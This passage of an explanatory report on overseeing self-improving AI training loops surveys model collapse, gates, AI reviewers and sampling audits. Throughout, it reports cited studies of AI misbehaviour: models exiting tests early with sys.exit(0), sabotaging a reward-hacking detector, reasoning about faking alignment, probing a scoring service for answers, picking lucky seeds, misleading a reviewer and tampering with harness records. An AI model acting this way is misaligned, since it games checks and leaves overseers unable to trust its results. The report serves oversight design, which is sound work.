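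*J-Zero* kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the two earlier methods that Chu and colleagues tested got worse after two rounds. But the assumed order of each pair is likely, not certain, to be correct. A challenger will sometimes write the better answer, and an assembled answer may be longer without being better. The judge also started as an existing reward model, so the loop did not create its standards from scratch. A reviewer could check a sample of the pairs by hand to see how often the assumed order holds.

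The wider literature fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked graders by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgment of its own work. They observe that loops with stronger graders have shown more convincing improvement.

### What repeated generation loses

A synthetic data pipeline can deteriorate even if every document in it looks fine. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model only on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the damage was minor.

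Rare material disappears first, and chance is enough to cause it. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and that each generation of 1,000 documents copies the proportions of the previous one except for random variation. The probability that the first generated set doesn't mention the disease is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Once the disease is gone from the data, later models can't learn about it. The chance that it has disappeared by the tenth generation is about 84%. A reviewer reading individual documents would have no reason to object to any of them.

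Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers rarely throw their old data away. They compared replacing the data each time with adding each new batch to everything collected so far, using models of text, images and molecules. Replacement made the models steadily worse, while accumulation prevented this. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, they also proved a limit. Let *E* be the error of the model trained on real data. After *n* generations, replacement gives an error of *nE*, but accumulation gives at most

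$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E$$

The terms shrink because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total each generation. At the tenth generation, the new batch is a tenth of the data, so it adds a hundredth of *E* to the squared error.

The proof assumes that the dataset keeps growing, which takes more computing every round. It also doesn't show that generated data helps. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which even a small fixed share of synthetic data stops a model from improving as its training set grows. Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in a 2025 review, and a loop can collapse under one but not another.

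In 2026, few researchers defend either extreme. Chen and colleagues' survey treats model collapse and loss of diversity as consequences of relying on weak graders, which suggests that a pipeline with outside checks can avoid them. A reviewer can usefully check how much real data remains in each round and whether rare topics still appear. These checks can miss problems, because a model can also pass on traits through generated data that seems unrelated to them.

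### When cheating on tests spreads

Even when people write the tests, a model can pass them without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when this kind of cheating succeeds. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program before the tests can fail and reports success.

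The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests that had nothing to do with passing coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half its responses to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

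Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A reviewer who read only chats after that training would have missed the problem. The training score didn't reveal it either, because successful cheating raised the score. The researchers found the misbehavior by running separate tests for sabotage and deception throughout training.

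The researchers made cheating easy on purpose, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in ordinary training. But it does show why reviewers shouldn't dismiss a cheated test as a local coding problem. The best remedy they found was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. This cut the broader misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model went on cheating. The broader misbehaviour apparently depended more on how the model interpreted the cheating than on the cheating itself.

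### Research agents and their scores

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

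The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 64.6% has recovered 23% of the gap, and one at 79.4% has recovered 97%.

In the experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic notes that people still chose the problem and created the scoring rubric.

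The agents also gamed the rubric in several ways:

- On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and read off whether it worked. They also worked out which model had written each solution and used that to guess whether it was correct.
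- Some trained the same method with many random seeds (the starting values that introduce chance into training), kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next.
- Some extracted answers from the scoring service. They changed one yes-or-no prediction, resubmitted the set, and saw whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

None of the researchers predicted these hacks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

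The scoring service was rewarding the gaming, so the team had to catch it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified such entries, and calls for people to inspect the results and methods of automated researchers. Neither account explains how the team spotted each hack, so it is hard to know how many it might have missed.

The 97% result comes from a set of chat examples that the team considered more resistant to hacking. The agents could still score their methods without limit, which let them tune the methods to the test and probably inflated the figure. When the team applied the best method to new subjects, it recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding worse. One leading method, tried with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, improved the score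 by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on the harder questions set aside for testing, so harder questions don't necessarily expose these shortcuts. The researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets, because the way people assembled a dataset may leave the same pattern in all of its parts.

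In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents develop training methods to counter ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents never saw the test questions, and another Claude model read each method's code before training could start. After the runs, Claude reviewed the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%).

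In 26 cases, an agent ran the same model again, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the model reviewing their proposal. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one cheating method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

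Reporting only the best of many identical runs can inflate a score by a surprising amount. If chance moves a score by a standard deviation of two points, the best of twenty runs will on average score 3.7 points above the true level. Each run is valid on its own, so the reviewer needs the log of all twenty to know that the reported score is inflated.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

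### Tampering with the harness

Some agents can edit their own harness, the code that runs the model, supplies its tools and measures its results. Such an agent could add two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits of this kind in the published records of five systems.

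They classify each case by where in the harness it occurs and what it violates. An edit can affect how the harness runs an agent, evaluates it, selects which version to keep, records the result, or passes material to later rounds. Their seven possible violations are:

- a measurement that doesn't support the claim made from it;
- a record that doesn't match what happened;
- a skipped or altered procedure;
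- access beyond what the agent may use;
- a change to a protected file or state;
- a result credited to the wrong source or version;
- a missing item, such as a deleted test.

To choose an auditor, Wang and colleagues took real harness changes and had a language model insert pairs of edits at the same places, one tampered and one harmless. They then asked several models to find the tampering. GPT 5.6 Luna found 75% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. GPT 5.6 Sol found 87% but wrongly flagged 9% and cost about thirty times as much. The researchers chose Luna for the full audit.

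In the table, a finding is an edit that Luna flagged as tampering. The last column counts findings still active in the best agent at the end of a run.

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Most affected part | Findings in final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running agents | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording | 3.5 |
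| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running agents | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents can change their workspaces and shared settings, but it doesn't evolve its own harness. The other four search for better agents or workflows by repeatedly changing code.

These rates are uncertain because they are one model's judgement, although Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its findings by hand. An auditor that wrongly flags 6% of harmless edits, with independent errors, would flag at least one in almost half of all rounds containing ten such edits. The planted harmless edits were deliberately confusing, so ordinary ones may cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering.

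"Tampering" is also a broad label here, covering careless record-keeping as well as faked results, because it requires neither intent nor a higher score. Nearly half of the tampering findings for AFlow concerned the source of a result. Such errors could still lead the system to keep the wrong version, though they sound less alarming than an invented accuracy figure.

The edits' persistence is more worrying than their frequency. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten rounds were still active in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds, even though the systems had repeatedly selected their best agents. A reviewer who read only the latest change would have missed these edits because they were already in the code it built on.

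### Where each fault becomes visible

These cases suggest three places to look, and each needs different evidence.

| Where the fault is visible | Faults | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Ending a test early; a troubling chain of thought; training data that copies a benchmark's format | The full output, including code and reasoning |
| A trend | Falling label accuracy; lengthening answers; one answer to every question; vanishing rare topics; repeated runs for luck | Samples from several rounds, checked in the same way, and a log of every attempt |
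| The grader or harness | An overwritten score; a deleted test; a scoring service that reveals answers; a judge that prefers its own mistakes | The code and its history, submissions to the scoring service, and the judge's verdicts on questions with known answers |

A single wrong label belongs in the first row if the reviewer can solve the problem, but every large dataset has some wrong labels. The drift in *R-Zero* is visible only when someone compares rounds using an outside answer key. The choice of trend also matters, because the benchmark score was still rising during the drift.

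The sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues found is visible in a single output, but only if somebody gives the model a task where sabotage is possible. Reading more of its ordinary chats wouldn't reveal it.

Harness faults are the easiest to miss because the reviewer's other evidence often passes through the harness. If an edit changes every recorded accuracy to 1.0, the agent's outputs may look ordinary and the accuracy trend will look excellent. To catch the fault, someone has to read the edit or measure the agent again with code the agent couldn't change.

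## Deciding what people must approve and what automatic checks can handle

The team in the running example can examine 20 of the 40 changes its loop accepts each day. If the reviewers take changes in order of arrival, they will spend as long on a new learning rate as on a rewritten grader. They would do better to review the changes that could do the most damage and leave the rest to automatic checks that the loop can't alter. AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but researchers disagree about how much to trust them.

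### Ranking changes by reach and reversibility

A change's reach is how much later work depends on it. Its reversibility is how easily the team could undo it, along with everything built on it. A faulty grader has wide reach because it affects every score from then on. It is also hard to undo: the team can restore the old version in a minute, but they still won't know which of the changes accepted in the meantime were mistakes. A poor learning rate usually spoils one training run, and the team will see the problem in the scores if the grader is sound.

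| Change to | Reach | What undoing it takes | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Every later score | Rescoring everything accepted since | Person |
| Data source or filter | Every model trained on the data | Retraining | Person |
| Agent's permissions | Whatever the agent can now touch | Sometimes impossible, as when data has left the system | Person |
| Held-out test | Every decision that relies on it | Impossible once the loop has seen the questions | Person |
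| Learning rate or batch size | Usually one run | Running it again | Automatic |

A held-out test is one whose contents the loop cannot see, train on or alter.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) supports ranking changes by their consequences. It sorts 695 incidents involving deployed agents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both autonomy levels it compares. The set-up around the agent affected how far a failure spread and whether anyone could undo it. Some incidents would have got past an approval checkpoint, so a change can be unsafe even if a person approves it.

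Suppose that 10 of the 40 daily changes are high-risk. Reviewing all 10 takes half the team's capacity and leaves time to review a sample of 10 from the other 30. This assumes that high-risk changes take no longer to review than the others. If they took twice as long, they would fill the whole day.

The sorting has to be automatic too, since having a person read 40 changes to find the important ten wouldn't save any review time. The safest rule sorts changes by which files and settings they touch, and ignores the agent's descriptions of them. Size is a poor guide, because lowering a data filter's pass mark from 3 to 2 edits one character but changes what every later model learns from. Changes to time limits and random seeds can also look routine, but both can raise a score without improving the model. A person should review any change the rule can't classify, and any change to the rule itself.

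### SEAL

The 30 routine changes still need a gate, a point the loop may not go beyond until it has passed a stated check or received a stated approval. The easiest gate to set up is a set of tests the loop writes for itself. Guo, Cao and colleagues tried this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), using language models that wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests that checked it. The researchers separately measured how each program played under conditions hidden from the model, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action.

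In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on tests the model wrote, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than one that chose its moves at random. This can happen without cheating, since a model that misunderstands the game can make the same mistake in both the program and its tests.

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL, in which the harness runs a hidden audit. One round goes like this:

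1. The model submits a new program and new tests.
2. The harness checks that the submission is valid.
3. It runs the model's tests and logs the result, which has no say in the decision.
4. It plays the current program and the new one on the same hidden games. Their average scores are *b* for the current program and *c* for the new one.
5. It accepts the new program if

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

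6. If the new program passes, it and its tests replace the old ones. Otherwise the old program and the old tests both stay. The model learns only whether the harness accepted or rejected its submission.

The subtracted term is an allowance for noise, with a fixed minimum $\delta_{\min}$ and a proportional part $\rho$. If the current program scores 20, with $\delta_{\min} = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the allowance is 2 and a new program passes with 18 or more. The allowance also permits a slow decline. Ten accepted programs in a row, each losing as much as the rule permits, would take the score from 20 to about 6.6. A team could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best earlier one.

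On the game Breakout, SEAL led to better final programs than no protection for all six models tested. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0, about the human reference score, and GPT-5.5's rose from 7.4 to 15.2. Each average covers only three runs, some of which differed widely. When Guo and colleagues let models edit their own tests only to strengthen them, four of the six ended up worse than with no protection, presumably because a model can make its tests stricter about the wrong thing.

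Keeping the audit scores secret also mattered. When the researchers showed them to the models, five of the six did worse than under SEAL and the sixth did equally well.

The hidden audit explains only part of the improvement, though. In a smaller comparison, four models each got the same number of attempts under three arrangements. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with a gate that relied on the model's own tests but kept the old version whenever a new one failed, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain in this comparison came from not overwriting good programs. The main experiment showed a wider gap between the two gates, so how much the audit itself contributes is uncertain.

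Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting a good change and $\beta$ the chance of accepting a bad one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently good and bad changes show up in that evidence, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, however clever the rule. A hidden audit helps only if it separates good from bad better than the visible evidence does, and it can fail too. In one run, SEAL accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its true performance had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates.

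### Regimes

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, used a held-out test on a loop that repairs an agent for answering questions about long chat histories. The loop finds the most common kind of failure it can repair and asks a language model to write the repair, often a change to the agent's prompt. The repair then has to pass four gates, with the cheapest first:

1. A program reads the repair without running it and looks for forbidden code or too much added text.
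2. The repair runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm.
3. The agent answers the 50 questions that the loop used to diagnose the failure. The repair must reduce that kind of failure without lowering the overall score.
4. The agent answers 100 held-out questions, and its accuracy must not fall.

Over five runs, the model wrote 44 repairs. The first gate rejected one, the third rejected 27 and the fourth rejected two, and the loop kept the other 14. The third gate therefore did most of the rejecting, although Nakajima credits the held-out gate with rejecting many repairs that fitted only the loop's own questions. The held-out questions were more useful for measuring the gains accurately. In an earlier run, the improvement was 18 percentage points on the loop's own questions but only 4 on the held-out ones.

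Four of the five runs finished 5 to 10 points higher on their held-out questions. The fifth kept six repairs but rose only from 78% to 79%, after reaching 85% partway through. The "must not fall" rule was too lenient, because a repair with no effect has about an even chance of passing. Nakajima estimates that the score varies by 2 to 4 points between runs anyway, and suggests requiring a larger gain and stopping once the gains level off.

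Gates can also be faulty. At one point, the loop was installing its prompt repairs in a part of the system that the evaluation never used, so every repair scored zero and the loop discarded it. Anyone reading the results would have concluded that prompt repairs don't work. Nakajima's tests had passed because they used only well-formed repairs, and he now tests the loop with broken ones too. The loop also logs every diagnosis, score and decision, so a person can later trace why a particular repair passed.

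### How a held-out test wears out

Each time a loop runs a held-out test, the result leaks a little information about the questions, even though they stay hidden. The loop keeps the changes that pass, and some of those pass because they happen to suit these questions. Over time, the score comes to overstate the model's true ability.

A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a limit on how large this error can get. Suppose that a loop has received *k* accept-or-reject answers from a test of *n* randomly chosen questions. With 95% confidence, the final model's score is within

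$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. The *k* appears because *k* yes-or-no answers can steer the loop towards any of $2^k$ final models, and the guarantee has to cover them all. With 10,000 questions, the margin is 1.5 percentage points after one answer, 4 after 40 answers and 12 after 400. The loop in the running example would reach 400 in a single day if every experiment consulted the test. With only 100 questions, as in *Regimes*, the margin is already 14 points before the loop receives any answers.

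This is a worst case, and the test will stay reliable for longer if the loop isn't trying to exploit it. An agent that probes for answers, as some of Wen and colleagues' agents did, comes closer to the worst case. The formula also helps explain why SEAL hides its scores. A 100-question test has 101 possible scores, so one exact score can reveal as much as six or seven accept-or-reject answers.

A team can keep a test useful for longer by first running checks that use few resources, so that fewer candidates reach it. The team should also count the answers given and replace the questions when the margin becomes too wide. A separate set that is never used to decide what the loop accepts can show how far the main test has drifted. Guo and colleagues kept such a set for their final measurements, and Nakajima proposes adding one.

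### VeriLoop

A held-out score can't be used to tell whether an agent's report matches its experiment. In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built two layers of checks that can help. In the first, ordinary programs trace the decimal numbers in a report back to the experiment's logs. They also scan the code for suspicious patterns, such as typed-in results or invented data that the script uses when the real data is missing. These programs use almost no compute. In the second layer, an AI auditor reads the code, logs and report.

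Seven of the 16 completed research projects in the test had defects. In the table, "Codex" refers to OpenAI's coding agent acting as auditor.

| Check | Defective projects blocked | Sound projects wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Codex | 7 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 7 of 7 | 2 of 9 |

With so few projects, the true rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the programs' recall, the share of defective projects they catch, runs from 36% to 92%. For Codex it runs from 65% to 100%. The researchers had also seen these projects before they finalised the programs' rules, and one of the programs' five catches was accidental, since they would have blocked that project even without its error. An audit of the labels changed one project from "defective" to "sound". Under the original label, Codex would have missed one defect in eight.

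A second trial used 21 tasks that the researchers hadn't seen when they wrote the rules. Agents completed 18 of them without any of the defects that the tasks were designed to provoke, so the trial couldn't measure recall. The programs wrongly flagged 2 of 289 numbers, each in a different report, so 11% of reports had a false alarm.

False alarms use up review capacity. If the programs wrongly blocked two in every nine of the 30 daily routine changes, people would have to clear six or seven a day, using most of the ten remaining reviews. Yang, Shi and colleagues therefore recommend letting only the code checks, which raised no false alarms, block changes automatically, and passing warnings about numbers to the AI auditor as evidence.

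*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes similar checks in a real project. AI agents wrote the experiment and analysis scripts. The researchers registered each experiment in advance and tested each analysis script on cases with known answers before using it on the results. An automated gate compared every reported number with the logs. The checks caught two errors, one of them in a draft that an agent had silently shortened.

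### What AI reviewers catch and miss

An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can merge. After looking back at earlier changes, the company estimated that this review would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial gain, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. The company doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The estimate also covers only bugs that caused noticeable incidents in a product, and many faults in a training loop never cause such incidents.

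AI reviewers will also read material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code, and one wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find the problem the AI reported. But another expert checked an AI's finding by asking Claude Code, and a third agreed with a criticism without having read all the code. Such confirmation isn't fully independent.

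An AI reviewer in a training loop should get the raw files as well as the agent's account of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues cite an audit of 144 AI-written papers in which AI reviewers missed 86% of the fabricated claims, although most of the fabricated results contradicted the experiments' logs. In another study they cite, access to code and logs raised the detection rate for problems from 55% to 82%.

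More detailed prompts and extra rounds of review can increase false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed instructions can lead models to report errors in correct code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no significant benefit from having a model review work in a fresh session instead of the one that produced it. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

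Using another copy of the same model has a further weakness. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from one model family share training data and blind spots, so the reviewer tends to miss what the writer missed. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a fraction *m* of faults, and that their misses have a correlation of *r*. The fraction that both miss is

$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

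If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second reviewer doesn't reduce the 20% that the first one misses.

A reviewing model from another developer might help, as might a written specification to compare the code with. The evidence on mixing models is limited. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues, Song found that a different model's review didn't consistently beat the same model's, but that combining the two raised the share of errors found from 43% to 57%. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) leaves the question to a future experiment with planted faults, because public records rarely show which model did the reviewing.

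### The compression argument

If AI reviewers do the reading, people will see mostly summaries. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much those summaries would have to leave out:

1. Ten thousand AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would generate about a trillion tokens a day.
2. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day. The AI output is roughly 10,000 times larger.
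3. Global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of agents keeps pace, the ratio reaches about a million after four years.

At the first ratio, a 500-word summary stands in for five million words, and four years later for 500 million. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking a process that keeps being right. The summariser would also have to be reliable and aligned, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

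The numbers are rough, and Lermen says the argument doesn't depend on them. A more serious objection is that nobody needs to read every token. Managers don't follow their staff's every thought, and the reviewers in the running example have 40 accepted changes to consider, not the full transcripts of 400 experiments. This makes the problem much smaller but doesn't remove it. For example, a summary of a winning run would leave out the failed attempts, which reviewers need to spot a lucky result.

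People who agree that the volume is overwhelming draw opposite conclusions. Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review cannot replace human understanding without a strong safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the arrangement is safe enough. They accept AI-written critiques that help a person review. But they note that nobody has yet demonstrated such a safety case, and they cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

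Others think that only AI can now do the reading. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra", an OpenAI model, to read the first one's output. In the same post, roon wrote that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. The startup Recursive openly pursues self-improving AI and uses automated review to look for reward hacking, though it acknowledges that safety is an open research problem.

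The case for AI review is strong for routine changes, because often nobody would read them otherwise. It is weaker for high-risk changes when there are few enough for people to read. Four reviewers can manage ten a day, so volume alone is no reason to hand that many to AI. A company with more high-risk changes than its reviewers can read must either slow down or let AI approve them. If it chooses AI, it should at least plant faults, including the kinds its own models make, to measure how many the AI reviewer misses.

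### An experiment with three human decision points

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a few well-placed human decisions make automated research more reliable. They had AI agents carry out social science studies on four datasets, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. The agents worked without interruption in 100 runs. In another 100, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. All 200 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

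Three experts judged the results and found at least one critical failure in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the others. The largest difference, 88% against 16%, was for Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human oversight helps most with material that is rare in a model's training data, though four datasets are too few to establish this.

The human decisions didn't produce the whole effect, because the second group also differed in other ways. Fixed programs prepared its data and calculated its results, while the uninterrupted agents wrote their own code for this. It also had extra AI agents that worked on the approvals. A follow-up experiment separated the human decisions from the fixed programs, with 20 runs for each combination:

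| Failure rate | With human decisions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

The human decisions cut failures by 25 percentage points when the agents wrote their own code, but by only 15 when fixed programs were already in place. Each group had 20 runs, so the 15-point difference amounts to three runs. If the human decisions had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about half the time.

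The scoring also favours the runs with human decisions. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed paper. That is reasonable for testing whether bad work gets out, but a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. The 16% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 84% of runs produced good research. The experts found the method for establishing cause and effect credible in only 65% of the runs with human decisions, compared with 31% of the others.

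In one case, the agents proposed to test whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers. A fixed program detected that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. The AI's early drafts played down this problem and suggested repairs. Later drafts gave it more weight, and the person making the final decision refused to approve the paper.

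Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for how much attention to spend at a decision point, with the remainder going to general oversight:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\psi_A}\ln\left(\frac{\chi\, n\, \psi_A}{\psi_Z}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of candidates the AI produces at that stage, and $\chi$ is higher when their quality varies less. The two $\psi$ terms measure how productive attention is at the decision point ($\psi_A$) and in general oversight ($\psi_Z$). The best share rises slowly as *n* grows. It is zero when $\chi n \psi_A$ is no larger than $\psi_Z$, so under this model, some stages are best left fully automatic. The experiment didn't test this formula, which depends on a simple assumption about how attention reduces the burden of handling many candidates.

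In the experiment, people had to approve the question and the method before they saw the final estimates. A training team could do the same with little extra work by having a reviewer approve or reject a new grader before anyone knows which checkpoint it scores highest, so that an impressive score can't sway the decision.

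## Auditing a sample of the work

In a sampling audit, reviewers closely examine part of the work to judge the whole. If they choose changes at random, they can use the faults they find to estimate how many remain in the changes they didn't read, just as a pollster can estimate a country's opinions from a thousand interviews. This works only for faults that are fairly common and that a person can recognise by examining one change.

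### How many reviews it takes to find a fault

Suppose that a share *p* of a loop's accepted changes are faulty, and that a reviewer who examines a faulty change spots the fault with probability *s*. If the reviewer picks a change at random, the chance of finding a fault in it is *ps*, and the chance of finding nothing is 1 − *ps*. The chance that *n* such reviews all find nothing is $(1-ps)^n$. If the team wants a probability *C* of finding at least one fault, it needs

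$$1-(1-ps)^n = C$$

Taking logarithms gives the number of reviews, which the team rounds up:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-ps)}$$

The loop in the running example accepts 40 changes a day, and its reviewers can examine 20. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, reviewers spot 70% of the faulty changes they review, and the team wants a 90% chance of finding at least one. Then *ps* is 0.014 and *n* is 163.3, so the team needs 164 reviews. If the reviewers pick all 20 daily changes at random, this takes 8.2 days, and by then the loop has accepted about 330 changes, of which six or seven are faulty on average.

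A team that reserves ten reviews a day for high-risk changes has ten left for the random sample. It then needs 16.4 days to review the sample, during which the loop accepts about 660 changes.

The table gives the number of reviews needed for a 90% chance under other assumptions.

| Share of changes that are faulty | Reviewers spot every fault | Reviewers spot 70% | Reviewers spot 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
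| 10% | 22 | 32 | 57 |
| 2% | 114 | 164 | 287 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 657 | 1,151 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of changes, so a loop that accepted 4,000 changes a day would still need only 164 reviews, which the same four reviewers could finish in 8.2 days. By then, though, the loop would have accepted about 33,000 changes, about 650 of them faulty. Sampling lets a small team detect a problem in a very fast loop, but it doesn't limit how much the loop builds on the problem before the team finds it.

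Reading faster doesn't necessarily help either. If the reviewers double their pace to 40 changes a day and their chance of spotting a fault drops from 70% to 30%, they need 383 reviews, which take 9.6 days. They now review every change instead of half of them, but they find the first fault later.

To use the formula, a team has to estimate *s*, which it can do by planting faults, but the estimate will be rough. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for *s* runs from about 48% to 85%, so the number of reviews needed could be from 135 to 239. Reviewing the 20 planted faults also takes a full day of the team's review capacity.

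### When a sample finds nothing

A clean sample doesn't mean that the work is free of faults. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how many faults it could still contain. They look for the highest fault rate at which *n* clean reviews in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-ps)^n = 0.05$$

The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small values $\ln(1-ps)$ is close to $-ps$. So with 95% confidence,

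$$p \le \frac{3}{ns}$$

The usual version of the rule is 3/*n*, which assumes that reviewers never miss anything. After 164 clean reviews, it gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the share of faulty changes. With reviewers who spot 70% of faults, the limit is 2.6%, or about one faulty change a day in a loop that accepts 40. To lower the limit to 0.5%, the team would need about 860 clean reviews, or 43 working days.

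A sample just large enough to find one fault is too small to measure the fault rate well. If the 164 reviews reveal three faults, the best estimate is again 2.6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 7.6%. A manager will need many more reviews to tell whether this month was worse than last month.

### Choosing what to review

In a random sample, every change has the same chance of being selected. The team should draw the sample after the loop has accepted the changes, using random numbers that the loop can't see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that an agent able to predict which work a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to that work.

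A random sample can miss a small but important group. Suppose 20 of the last 400 changes affected a data filter, and an auditor has time to review 20 changes. A random sample of that size will miss all the filter changes about 35% of the time. In stratified sampling, the auditor sorts the changes into groups and then draws at random within each. Five of the 20 reviews could then go to the filter changes and 15 to the rest.

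The auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose that 10% of the loop's ten daily high-risk changes are faulty, and 1% of its 30 routine ones. If the auditor examines equal numbers from both groups, about 5.5% of the sample will be faulty, but the rate for the whole loop is

$$\frac{10 \times 10\% + 30 \times 1\%}{40} = 3.25\%$$

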